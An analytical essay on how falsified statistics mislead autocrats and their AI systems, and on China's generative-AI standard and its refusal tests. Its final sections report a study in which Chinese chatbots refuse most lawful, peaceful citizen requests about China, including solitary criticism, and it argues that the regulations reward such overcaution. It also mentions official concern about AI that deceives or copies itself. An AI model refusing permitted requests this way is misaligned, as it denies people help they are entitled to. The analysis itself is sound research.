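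Wallace (2014), in *Juking the Stats?*, turned Li's habit into a test. Officials have more reason to falsify GDP than electricity figures, because GDP makes headlines and affects promotions, while hardly anyone notices electricity figures. For 30 provinces from 2000 to 2009, Wallace subtracted electricity consumption growth from reported GDP growth. He then compared this gap in years when a province changed its Party secretary or governor with the gap in other years.

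The gap was about one percentage point larger in years with a change, and it stayed about that size after he allowed for industrial growth, income and the size of the service sector. In quarterly data for 2001 to 2008, with electricity production used instead, the gap increased by between 1.2 and 1.6 points. An extra 1.5 points could turn a middling province with 10% growth into a top performer.

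The evidence is good but not overwhelming. Three of the four annual estimates are statistically significant only by a loose standard. Politicians might also have stimulated the real economy before a promotion in ways that used little electricity, but the effect remained when Wallace checked the most likely routes, services and construction. He could not tell whether the departing leader or the new one was responsible. His method also misses exaggeration that happens every year, because it only compares some years with others. The provinces' GDP figures did add up to more than the national total, though a 2004 census suggested that their growth rates had been about right on average.

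The central government may have falsified figures too. In early 2009, during the global financial crisis, national electricity production was 10% lower than a year earlier, but reported GDP growth fell only to 6.8%.

Senior officials seem to know that provinces exaggerate their figures, but still use them to judge people. Wallace explains that monitors who work under a local leader have accurate information but are unwilling to report it, while outsiders would report it but don't have it. Elections and protests would reveal more, but they can also bring down the government. He adds that the exaggeration may be partly a ritual by which officials show that they understand how the system works. If so, a ruler who installed software to correct the figures would be targeting a practice that his government does not entirely consider a problem.

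### What a model learns from false records

Suppose a ministry trains models to estimate provincial growth from electricity, freight and other records, using past GDP reports as the correct answers. In this invented country, every province grows by 9% a year, but governors report 10% whenever a promotion is near. If a model also has the dates of appointments, it will learn to add a percentage point in those years. The ministry then tests the models on reports it set aside. Those reports contain the same false figures, so a model that adds the extra point will score better than one that correctly estimates 9%, and the ministry will choose the less accurate model.

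With more data of the same kind, the model would only reproduce the exaggeration more precisely. The ministry also cannot correct for it by subtracting a point from every figure, because officials do not always falsify in the same direction. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect local authorities to suppress alerts when their leaders demand stability and to inflate threats when their leaders demand vigilance. If a county has 100 protests every year, but its officials report 60 in a year when leaders want stability and 140 in a later year when they want vigilance, a model trained on those reports will show unrest more than doubling.

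Correct calculations from false figures can do terrible harm. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials exaggerated the grain harvest to please their superiors. The central government believed them and took its normal percentage of the reported harvest. If a village harvested 100 tonnes, reported 200 and owed 30%, the state would take 60 tonnes and leave 40 instead of 70. Wallace writes that this and other policies caused a famine that killed about 30 million people.

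A ruler could follow Li's example and train his AI on records that are hard to falsify, but officials can learn which records he is using. A governor who knew that the model gave weight to rail freight could send half-empty trains back and forth and pay the fees from the provincial budget. Even routine energy statistics have been wrong for political reasons. Around 2000, after the Chinese government had ordered small coal mines to close because they were dangerous, official figures understated the country's coal consumption.

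Automatic sensors are harder to manipulate than clerks, but officials can still skew the data by choosing where to put them. Wallace writes that the authorities moved Beijing's official air-quality monitors towards suburbs with cleaner air. In October 2011 the American embassy's monitor gave a reading beyond the top of its scale while the city reported slight pollution. Part of the difference arose because the two measured particles of different sizes, and the city's monitors could all have been working properly.

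### Red codes in Henan

In 2022, local officials in Henan province falsified data in the Covid health code system to control people. Several rural banks there had frozen customers' deposits after a corruption scandal, and depositors planned to travel to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest. To stop them, officials reportedly turned the depositors' health codes red remotely. The city's discipline inspectors later counted 1,317 depositors with falsely red codes and announced punishments for five officials.

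The system gave officials the power to restrict people's movements for the sake of public health, and they used that power, without hacking anything, against people who threatened to embarrass the province. They also falsified the system's data, so a model trained on the codes to predict outbreaks would have learned that people with savings in certain Henan banks were likely to be infectious.

The deception failed because the depositors could see it. Healthy people whose phones showed red knew something was wrong, and could find out that it had happened to other depositors too. But most police software scores are secret. If an official had instead raised the depositors' scores in a police database of suspected troublemakers, the depositors might never have known, and the discipline inspectors would have had no public scandal to investigate.

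Higher authorities eventually had a reason to correct the abuse, because it had discredited a policy Beijing cared about. But they learned of it from citizens' complaints, which the officials had been trying to prevent.

### What the new systems send upward

China's newer systems collect far more information than the health codes did. Pudong, a district of Shanghai, has a "City Brain" that tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to illegal dumping. By 2021 it was connected to at least 290,000 cameras. ASPI found a 2023 procurement document from one town in the district, Zhangjiang, for software that watches for crowds and raises an alarm. The supplier was ultimately Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company. The town's system can pass its alarms up to the district.

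A town official cannot easily stop a camera from recording a crowd, so the district probably learns things that the town would have left out of a written report. But the City Brain belongs to Pudong's own government, so it helps the district watch its towns but does not necessarily help Beijing watch Pudong. Many of the other buyers that ASPI identifies are also local, including a county police bureau in Gansu that uses DeepSeek to analyse suspects' movements. If each level of government buys its own system, each can see more of what the level below is doing while still controlling what it reports to the level above.

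Complaint hotlines show how local officials could still distort the information an AI system receives. Chinese cities take complaints on a common telephone number, 12345, and Beijing ranks its neighbourhoods partly by how many complaints they resolve and how satisfied the callers are. If software analysed the recordings, the city's leaders could learn what callers said without relying on a neighbourhood official's summary. But the official still reports whether he has solved the problem, and he has good reason to press the caller to say she is satisfied. Petitions have a similar weakness. Software can analyse every letter that arrives in the capital, but it may miss the complaints of petitioners whom local police stop at the railway station.

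AI that monitors public opinion could bypass some local officials. ASPI reports that the Chinese government is developing, and in some cases testing, AI that analyses public sentiment in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because DeepSeek and most other commercial models are not good enough in those languages. An analyst in Beijing who cannot read Tibetan now has to rely on someone who can, often a person with local ties. A good Tibetan model would remove that dependence, but it could still analyse only what Tibetans dared to say.

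In the courts, software already checks officials' decisions. Shanghai's prosecutors began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents in 2023. If the resulting system recommends prosecution and the prosecutor intends to drop the case, or it recommends prison and he prefers probation, he has to explain why and fill in an approval form. This gives his superiors a record of every disagreement, which they could use to find prosecutors who take bribes to let people go.

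But the form also makes it easier to agree. Suppose that prosecutors used to disagree with the software in 10 cases out of 100, and that they were right in eight of them. Once each disagreement means extra paperwork and a possible reprimand, they might disagree in only two. Their superiors would see agreement rise from 90% to 98% and might conclude that the software had improved, when prosecutors were just correcting it less often. Future models would then learn from those decisions. Chinese courts convict 99.7% of defendants, so the records contain few acquittals from which a model could learn to recognize a mistaken prosecution.

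ASPI warns that both the agencies that adopt AI and the companies that sell it have a motive to exaggerate what it can do, and that some of the claimed capabilities may be just marketing. Dozens of police announcements about DeepSeek may therefore be better evidence of what Beijing wants to hear than of how police stations work. If a leader asked for a national count of AI deployments, agencies would have a motive to inflate it, as with the statistics Wallace studied.

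### Getting the police to act

AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but they still depend on people to carry out coercion. Lian calls this authoritarian AI's last-mile problem. Even if the software gives the police an accurate list of 100 people who are organising a protest, officers still have to visit each of them.

After the 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns, Chinese police tracked down even protesters who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer, according to ASPI. They then visited them at home and warned them not to protest again. This was an easy test of obedience, because the crowds had gone, the government was secure, and officers had little to lose by giving a warning on a doorstep. An order to fire on a crowd that might win is much harder to obey.

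AI could also help a ruler watch his own enforcers. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) argues that officials have been able to resist abuses of power because politicians cannot fully observe them. Governments are now collecting more data on their staff, and AI can combine records once kept in separate systems, so leaders can identify and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal.

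A simple model, made up for this purpose, shows how the arguments of Lian and Nagawa fit together. A police officer receives an order he dislikes. He obeys if

p(1 − r)F > c + rL

Here p is the chance that his superiors notice if he refuses, F is the punishment, and r is his own estimate of the chance that the government will fall. If it does fall, nobody will punish him for refusing, but the new government may punish him for having obeyed, and L is his loss from that punishment. Finally, c is how much he dislikes the job itself.

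Let F and L both be 10 and c be 2. In quiet times, when the government's chance of falling (r) is 5%, an officer whose superiors notice only one refusal in five (p = 20%) will not obey. If AI raises p to 90%, he obeys, as Nagawa would expect, but he stops once he thinks the government has more than a 37% chance of falling. Perfect surveillance of the police, with p at 100%, raises that threshold only to 40%. Watching officers more closely therefore greatly reduces everyday shirking but does very little to prevent a mutiny.

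In the model, r is fixed, but in practice it depends on what officers think their colleagues will do. A government that persuades officers that revolt is hopeless lowers r for all of them. But if a few units publicly refuse orders, r will rise for every other officer, and obedience could collapse as suddenly as the public's loyalty does in Kuran's theory.

The officers who act on the system's output also supply much of its next round of data. An officer who does not want to visit a suspect can stay in his car and type "nothing unusual" into the system. The software then records no problem at that household and lowers its risk estimate for the street. If he wants to look busy, he can instead report a successful visit and invent a few suspicious neighbours.

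Officers who obey a system without question cause a different problem, because they don't correct its mistakes. Early versions of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, software for mass surveillance and arrests in Xinjiang, contained errors that wrongly classified some people as high-risk. ASPI reports that police had orders to follow it unquestioningly. An officer who knew that someone on his list was harmless had no useful way to correct the error. To get honest corrections, a ruler would have to let his police disagree with the software, which would also give them an excuse to disobey it.

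### Replacing the enforcers

Some rulers would rather have fewer people to supervise. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises an article in which he and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that autocrats can use AI to monitor disloyal subordinates or replace them. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters do not exist, and that they need no salary and cannot get arrested. They also cannot protest on air, as the Russian television employee Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022 when she ran onto a live broadcast with an anti-war sign. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials.

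Reading the news and processing forms are much easier to automate than arresting someone. Automation makes the ruler more dependent on the engineers who could alter an AI's reports. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who installed and overthrew Roman emperors.

Russia has taken care to keep such people. When IT specialists began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Kremlin deferred their conscription, exempted their companies from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. That September it also exempted them from mobilisation. These measures show that the government thought IT specialists would be hard to replace, but not that anyone feared betrayal, since Russia's banks and arms factories needed programmers as well.

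### The armed forces

Generals are especially dangerous to a ruler because they command enough force to remove him. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary group, sent his troops towards Moscow, and Vladimir Putin depended on his security services to tell him what was happening. Gunitsky expects future rulers to receive warnings of a revolt through software that sorts intercepted messages, camera footage and regional reports. An engineer who had made a deal with the rebels could delay the alerts by a few hours without having to invent anything.

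The Russian example is a hypothetical scenario based on a real mutiny, and no AI system is known to have failed Putin that day. But it suggests that a ruler would want a military warning system to collect information that a rebellious commander cannot withhold, such as data on fuel deliveries, railway movements and civilian phone traffic, and to treat a sudden silence as a warning.

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found Chinese defence experts who worried that the country's armed forces could not yet collect and manage the data that military AI needs, or build systems that commanders could trust. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so most of its data on how units perform must come from exercises. The officers who run an exercise have the same reason to exaggerate as a governor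 reporting on growth. If a brigade rehearses an attack until it succeeds and submits only the final attempt, a model trained on that record will learn that such attacks work.

Leaders can waste a machine's advice by trusting it too little, but trusting it too much is dangerous when the training data make their own side look better than it is. A model trained on exercise reports that play down failures might forecast a 90% chance of success. A commander who had watched the rehearsals would know how many attempts had failed, but the general staff would see only the forecast. The model could therefore lead a ruler into a disastrous war even though no adviser had decided to lie.

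AI also complicates the Communist Party's control of the Chinese armed forces, which belong to the Party rather than to the state. Most units have a political commissar who shares authority with the commander. The commissar promotes loyalty and gives the leadership a second source of information about the unit. If both officers rely on the same software, their reports to Beijing may contain the same mistake. If software decides faster than they can confer, the commissar can no longer stop an action before it happens. A leadership worried about coups would probably accept slower decisions to keep a second person who could refuse.

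### Can AI audit the officials?

China has tried using AI to catch dishonest officials. A system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, according to Gunitsky. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019, under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Gunitsky suggests it probably worked too well. It may also have made too many mistakes, since the number flagged doesn't show how many were guilty.

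Such a system is powerful because a lie has to be consistent with many records at once. An official who gives a road contract to his brother-in-law can falsify the tender, but he would also have to alter the company register, the family records and the bank transfers, which different offices keep. An AI can compare these records for every contract in a province, which no team of human auditors has time to do.

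Small exaggerations in statistics are much harder to catch. A rough calculation from the uncertainty in Wallace's estimates suggests that the gap between GDP growth and electricity growth varies by about four points for reasons unrelated to changes of leadership. Suppose an auditor sets the threshold for suspicious gaps so that 5% of honest provinces are flagged. The auditor would catch only 8% of provinces that had added one point to their growth. Using two more measures, each as erratic as electricity but with unrelated errors, would raise that to about 11%. If provinces had added ten points, the auditor would catch about 80% of them using the electricity figures alone.

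So an audit of this kind would stop the most outrageous lies but not the modest ones, including those that Wallace found. It would still be very useful to a ruler, since the exaggerations that starved villages during the Great Leap Forward were not modest.

To catch more, the auditor needs to receive the original records before the officials it is judging can alter them, along with a log of every later change. In Henan, such a log could have shown who turned the codes red and whether any medical test supported the change. The auditor must also report to someone outside the local chain of command. If its findings go first to the governor, he will learn which of his lies it can detect and can make them harder to detect.

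The ruler also has to decide whose records to include. Corruption that matters politically often involves senior officials, their relatives and the security services. If he exempts them, the system will catch county clerks and miss the people who could overthrow him. If he includes them, he creates a complete file on his allies, which would be valuable to any rival who obtained it. Those allies would also have strong reason to do to the new system what local officials did to Zero Trust. The loyalty–competence trade-off applies here too, because a ruler who chose his ministers for loyalty may not want to know how many of them steal.

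If officials lose their jobs over every bad figure, a better auditor gives them more reason to corrupt the records at their source, by moving monitors, discouraging complaints or stopping petitioners. To get accurate data, a ruler would have to punish false reports more severely than bad results, and officials would have to believe that he would do so.

The ruler would also have to let the auditor report on his own decisions. If it finds that one governor has exaggerated growth, that governor is probably to blame, but if 25 out of 30 have done so, the more likely explanation is that the ruler set a target nobody could meet.

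## How China writes political limits into AI rules and tests

The Chinese government sets numerical targets for AI companies, as it does for provincial governors. Before a company releases a general-purpose chatbot, the chatbot should refuse at least 95% of the questions in one test and no more than 5% of those in another. The company writes the questions and marks the answers itself. Related rules cover every earlier stage. To explain them, this section follows an invented company in Hangzhou from collecting its training data to releasing its chatbot.

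### The Interim Measures

The company's legal duties come from the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven agencies issued together. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", twelve values that the Communist Party promotes, including patriotism and harmony but also democracy and freedom. The company needs more specific instructions than this, because an engineer who trained a chatbot to defend democracy in the ordinary sense would soon get into trouble.

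Article 4 also prohibits content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability, along with terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". It requires companies to make their services more accurate, but has no rule for an accurate answer that harms the nation's image.

Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Social mobilization is close to collective-action potential, which predicted what censors deleted in 2011. But those censors judged posts about particular events, while regulators apply this phrase to whole services, including nearly every public chatbot.

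The details are in a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), usually known as GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it in May 2026. Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. The standard builds on *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. The 2024 document had no legal force, but regulators used it to judge companies' security assessments, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. The 2025 standard is also only recommended.

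### What the chatbot may read

The company must check a random sample of a source, such as a website or a published dataset, before collecting text from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning it contains any of 29 listed risks, the company must not use that source. It repeats the check on the data it collects, then filters everything with keywords, software classifiers or human spot checks.

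The filtered data must then pass an inspection. People check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must be clean. Under the 2024 document, the 4,000 items came from the whole collection. A company that trains on text, images and video now has to check at least 12,000 by hand.

Under the 5% limit, whether a company can use a source depends on the share of its content that breaks the rules. If 4,000 of a website's 100,000 articles break them, the company can filter those out and use the rest. If 6,000 do, it can't use any of the site, including the other 94,000 articles. A foreign news site devoted to Chinese politics would probably fail, while an encyclopedia containing the same articles among millions of others might pass.

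The 2024 document also banned companies from training on any information that China blocks. The final standard omits this ban, which may let companies use the harmless parts of blocked websites, although other laws still apply. Chinese models would then have more foreign writing to learn from. Such writing improved the censorship AI in Yang's experiment. But companies still have to filter out frank political writing, the part that would help a model recognise discontent.

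Regulators cannot easily check whether companies follow these rules. The pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise reports in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that several Chinese lawyers consider the rules on tracing data hard to enforce, and cites a technology worker in Beijing who thinks companies may hide data that breaks the rules. CSET (2025) also doubts that companies will follow the standards closely while rushing to develop new models.

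### The 31 risks

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. For each risk, it sets the minimum number of keywords and test questions that the company should prepare.

| Group | Risks | Keywords per risk | Content questions per risk | Must-refuse questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 8 | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | none | 20 | none |
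| Violating other people's rights | 7 | none | 20 | none |
| Failing the needs of special services, such as medicine | 2 | none | 20 | none |

Most of the list would be familiar to regulators elsewhere. CSET describes bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as widely recognised risks internationally, and many governments also restrict terrorist propaganda and defamation. The clearest exceptions are three risks in the first group: inciting people to subvert the state, harming the national interest or image, and undermining national unity or social stability.

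Bit Wise concludes from the quotas that the standard's main purpose is political censorship. The quotas only partly support this, because the first group also includes terrorism and a combined risk for violence and pornography, each with the same 200-keyword minimum as subversion. The minimums for individual risks add up to 2,500 keywords, but the whole list must contain at least 10,000. The company chooses the subjects of the other 7,500 and could use most of them for politics.

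The company should update the keywords at least once a week, which lets it block a new joke about a leader soon after the joke spreads. But a keyword filter is a crude tool for selective censorship. If the company adds the name of a village where people are protesting, the filter may block a villager's complaint to the province as well as a call to gather.

The standard's idea of accuracy could also make it harder for a government to learn the truth. A chatbot's answers should agree with "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". Where people hide their opinions, the mainstream perception that a developer can observe includes a good deal of pretence. A chatbot trained to agree with it could repeat the public's false enthusiasm for a policy and still count as accurate.

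The 2024 document told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or help someone make biological weapons. The final standard leaves these dangers out, although China's separate AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 covers such risks.

### Training and testing the answers

In post-training, the company's staff label examples to train the model. Some labels teach it to do useful tasks, and safety labels teach it to avoid the 31 risks. A reviewer must approve every safety label but has to check only a sample of the others. An early draft of a companion standard would have required at least 30% of all labels to be safety labels.

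The company then asks the model questions about all 31 risks. It needs at least 2,000 questions and should update them every month. People check the answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, and software checks another sample of at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers in each sample must contain none of the risks.

This pass mark applies to the model's output before any filter changes it, so a company has to train the limits into the weights. It can't expect to pass by putting a keyword filter in front of an unrestricted model.

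A model can pass with 100 bad answers out of 1,000, which would be too many for a service with millions of users, so the standard also requires the company to screen what users type and employ people to monitor the service. The 2024 document required companies to suspend or otherwise restrict anyone who entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day. The final version lets each company set its own limit, but the company must announce the rule to its users.

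### Questions it must refuse and questions it must answer

The remaining tests measure refusals. A model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously meant to make it produce forbidden content, and "all other questions shall be answered". The company writes at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and at least 500 that it must answer, then tests the model on at least 300 from each set. The model passes if it refuses at least 95% of the must-refuse questions and no more than 5% of the must-answer ones. These figures have not changed since 2024.

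Without the must-answer test, the safest chatbot would be one that refused everything. It would score 100% on the must-refuse test and probably do well on the content test too, since a refusal contains little to object to. The government evidently thinks that refusing this much would be harmful.

The subjects of the must-answer questions suggest what harm refusals would do. There must be at least 20 questions on each of 13 subjects: China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, along with gender, age, occupation and health. A chatbot that refused to discuss China's national heroes would embarrass the government and leave users to read about them elsewhere. The list does not include corruption, unpaid wages, land seizures or the conduct of local officials, the subjects on which the leadership most needs honest complaints.

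The must-answer test also counts only whether the model answers, while the content test covers what it may say. Suppose the company includes a question about the Great Leap Forward under history. Refusing counts against the model. If it answers that the Party's policies caused a famine, a marker may judge that this harms the national image. The safest way to pass both tests is to give the official version.

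Under the general rule, the chatbot should help a villager write a letter of complaint, because the request is neither extreme nor an obvious attempt to produce forbidden content. In this respect the standard protects useful criticism. It became slightly more permissive in 2025, when its drafters dropped an instruction to guide models towards "positive" content.

But the test gives the villager little protection. Suppose the company's 500 must-answer questions include 20 requests for help with complaints against officials, and the model refuses all 20 but answers the other 480. A sample of 300 would contain 12 of the refused questions on average, and the limit is 15 refusals. The model would pass about 95% of the time, even though it never helps anyone complain about an official. The company could also leave such requests out, because the standard does not require any.

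The exception for specialised models also favours refusal. A medical chatbot, for example, does not have to answer questions about Chinese history, such as those about a famine, but the company should then move those questions to the must-refuse set.

The standard also doesn't define a refusal. If a model refers the villager to the government's complaints office, one tester might count this as a refusal and another as a helpful answer. The company would have good reason to count deflections as answers in the must-answer test and as refusals in the must-refuse test.

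### Filing with the regulator

The company then sends the regulator its documents, including the self-assessment, the rules for labelling data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. It also gives the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration an account so that officials, or outside testers working for them, can try the chatbot before its release. If they dislike its answers, the company has to retrain it and let them test it again. Bit Wise describes this process in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, using Chinese policy documents and interviews with lawyers in 2024.

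Angela Huyue Zhang described this process as registration, while Matt Sheehan thought regulators were treating it more like a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. For public chatbots, the lawyers' accounts support Sheehan. A company cannot formally fail, but it can spend a long time retraining its model. By August 2024, 190 models had completed the process. The regulator does not publish unsuccessful applications, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate.

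According to the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's filing guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a business can use a simpler registration if it builds its public service on a model that another company has already filed. The limits one developer trains into its model can therefore spread to many other companies' services.

The regulator has the same reason to doubt a company's test results that Beijing has to doubt a governor's growth figures, since both come from someone who wants them to look good. Companies may use outside testers, but Bit Wise reports that almost none do. But the regulator can question the chatbot itself, which is much easier than measuring a province's economy.

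China's local officials often demand higher scores than the standard requires, according to NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services. NetEase recommends preparing 5,000 to 10,000 content questions instead of 2,000, and showing that the model refuses at least 97% of the must-refuse questions. The higher refusal rate also makes a model less likely to fail by chance. A model that refuses 95% of such questions in the long run would pass a random test of 300 only about 57% of the time, compared with about 98% for a model that refuses 97%.

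The lawyers agreed that officials mainly check whether a chatbot's content is acceptable, but there is no official account of what they ask it. If they mostly look for forbidden answers, a company could learn from the review that extra refusals are safe, whatever its own must-answer test shows. Officials also have a reason to accept extra refusals, because they are more likely to have to explain why they approved a chatbot that insulted Xi Jinping than one that refused to help with a letter.

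### Who pays for each mistake

Once the chatbot is public, the Interim Measures treat the company as the producer of the chatbot's content and make it responsible for that content. A company that finds illegal content must stop it, correct the model through measures such as retraining, and report it to the authorities. The authorities can issue a warning, order corrections or, in serious cases, suspend the service. They can also pursue criminal charges if the company has committed a crime.

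The measures set no specific penalty for refusing a legitimate question. Failing the must-answer test might delay the chatbot's release, and frustrated users might leave for a competitor. Users can also complain to the company. But the company is required to correct its model for giving a bad answer, not for refusing unnecessarily. Repeated corrections could make the model refuse more and more.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how far the company's interests may differ from the government's. Suppose that answering a question about a land seizure earns the company a hundredth of a yuan in goodwill, and that an answer leading to a suspension costs it 10 million yuan. The company should refuse if it thinks the chance of a suspension is greater than one in a billion. The government might value the same conversation at 10 yuan for what it reveals about the county. If a bad answer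 would also cost the government 10 million yuan, the government should accept a risk of up to one in a million. The company would therefore refuse questions with as little as a thousandth of the risk the government would accept.

This supports the prediction by Liu and colleagues that companies will refuse too much. The government could correct the imbalance by penalising unnecessary refusals or rewarding companies for passing on users' complaints, but the Interim Measures do neither. They require companies to keep records and notify the authorities when someone uses the chatbot for illegal activities, and they prohibit them from unlawfully giving users' conversations to others. The authorities are therefore more likely to hear about a user who tried to organise a protest than about a thousand users with unpaid wages, unless they obtain the records in some other way.

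### Chatbots that act as companions

If the Hangzhou company wants its chatbot to act as a friend or romantic partner, it must also follow rules that took effect on 15 July 2026. These rules apply to services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). Unlike the national standard, they are binding. They were part of a wider set of new rules that also dealt with AI ethics and AI agents (Zhao, *China's new AI rules*, 2026).

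The new rules keep the familiar political limits and also ban rumours, incitement of "group confrontation" and "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. Training data must comply with core socialist values. A company must submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

Other parts of the rules protect users in ways that people in many countries would support. Companies must not offer virtual partners to minors, and must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user seems likely to commit suicide, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or an emergency contact.

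The rules also forbid companions from "excessively catering to users", in effect a ban on some forms of sycophancy. But they don't cover work assistants or services that answer factual questions. They therefore don't stop an official's drafting assistant from flattering him, although his mistakes could affect far more people than a lonely user's.

Ordinary fines are small, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), and rise to 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. An order to stop the service would cost a large company far more, so it still has a reason to refuse doubtful requests.

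Users may tell an AI companion what they really think of the government. The company must not share these conversations with third parties unless the user agrees or the law provides otherwise. The legal exception could give the authorities access under other laws, and users who suspect this have the same reason to hide their views as they do elsewhere.

### Are the government's own systems exempt?

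A ruler who wants a cautious chatbot for the public and a frank one for himself needs different rules for each. The Interim Measures allow this because they cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. Businesses, universities and certain other organisations may develop and use AI internally without following them. The list of these organisations does not name government departments or the armed forces, but it is open-ended, and a system that does not serve the public falls outside the measures anyway. The law firm Han Kun (2023) also reads them as excluding research and internal applications.

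In practice, many government offices will still use restricted models. *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and the state planning agency, advise departments to use only filed models for general tasks such as answering questions and drafting documents. Filed models have passed through the public system of tests and reviews. The guidelines also tell departments to control sensitive content in government models, decide which questions a model should answer or refuse, and have news organisations help review the training data. A department that itself offers an AI service must follow the Interim Measures, as a company must.

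So the county chief who asks AI to draft his report will probably use a model that has learned to protect the national image. Under the guidelines, counties should, in principle, use the same models as the governments above them. This could stop the chief from buying a system that hides his failures, but every county in a province would then miss the same problems.

Departments have more freedom with specialised work such as law enforcement and predicting market risks, for which they may train models on their own data and expert knowledge. A police force could use this freedom to build a tool that recognises forbidden ideas instead of avoiding them. The guidelines also encourage departments to judge whether policies are working by using AI to analyse public feedback and satisfaction. They do not specify whether this requires a filed model, which might miss the complaints that a ministry most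 needs to read.

The guidelines leave classified systems to the national authority that protects state secrets, and they contain no rules on what a classified model may tell its users. None of these documents mentions the armed forces. The leadership is therefore free to give its own advisers and generals a franker AI than the public gets, but it is not publicly known whether it has. If the army adapted a publicly available Chinese model, it would start with weights that a company had trained to pass the regulator's tests, and its engineers would have to find and remove the tendency to refuse that those tests reward.

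## What Chinese models refuse, and what the state loses by it

Chinese companies write their own refusal tests, so a pass is little evidence of how the finished chatbot would respond to a citizen with a grievance. In September 2026 Liu and colleagues published an experiment in which they sent requests from such a citizen to ten models. Four were from American companies (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and four from Chinese companies (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6). The other two were small open-weight models, one from each country.

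The user always described himself as an ordinary citizen and asked for something lawful and peaceful. The requests covered 18 policies, on matters such as the minimum wage, pensions, election procedures and online speech. Each policy had 12 versions, which varied whether the user supported or opposed it, whether he wanted to organise other people or act alone, and whether the cities he named were in China, in a foreign democracy or invented. In one version he wanted to recruit residents of Zhengzhou and Qingdao to demonstrate at the same hour, and in the matching solitary version he wanted help with an opinion piece for local newspapers.

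### The same request in different countries

In English, the models refused these shares of the requests:

| Type of request | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| About China | 86% | 23% |
| About a foreign democracy | 24% | 0% |
| About an invented place | 28% | under 1% |
| Organising other people | 60% | 15% |
| Working alone | 33% | under 1% |

The requests differed between countries only in the names of the cities and the government, so general caution about politics cannot explain the Chinese models' 62-point gap between China and foreign democracies. Kimi gave a practical plan to a user who wanted to organise a petition in Canadian cities, but when the cities were Chinese, it replied that citizens may express their opinions in accordance with the law and referred the user to official channels.

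The Chinese models also refused many people who wanted to help the government. They refused 54% of requests to organise in support of it and 24% of requests to express support. They refused 66% of requests to organise against it and 42% of requests to express opposition. On average, organising raised the refusal rate by 27 percentage points and opposition raised it by 15. King and colleagues found similar priorities among human censors in 2011.

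The models differed a good deal, however. Doubao refused organising requests 49 percentage points more often than solitary ones, while DeepSeek refused them 2 points less often. DeepSeek refused 90% of all requests about China, which left little room for organising to raise its refusal rate. The researchers also tried 12 requests with no political content, such as help with a charity book drive. Organising raised the Chinese models' refusal rate on these by 8 points, or two extra refusals. The effect was much larger for political requests, but four models are too few to establish that difference firmly.

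### Criticism that the models recognise and still refuse

For a ruler who wants to hear complaints, the most worrying figure should be that the Chinese models refused 42% of critical requests even when the user was not trying to organise anyone. That average includes criticism of foreign and invented governments, which the models were more willing to help with. The four models refused 248 of the 288 requests about China. Half of the 288 involved organising, and even if the models refused all 144 of those, they must have refused at least 104 of the other 144, or 72%. Some of those other requests asked for help praising a policy, which the models generally refused less often than criticism.

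Liu and colleagues tested whether the Chinese models could tell criticism from organising by giving them the same requests in Chinese and asking them only to classify each one. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95% of the solitary criticism as not organising anyone. The models could therefore make the distinction that selective censorship requires, but they often did not apply it when deciding what to refuse.

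Doubao refused even classification requests in 61 of 72 attempts when they involved political organising in China, but in only one of the other 360 political cases. A police force that built a monitoring tool on this version of Doubao would usually get no label for the posts it most wanted to find, but it could treat a refusal as a fairly accurate sign of such a post.

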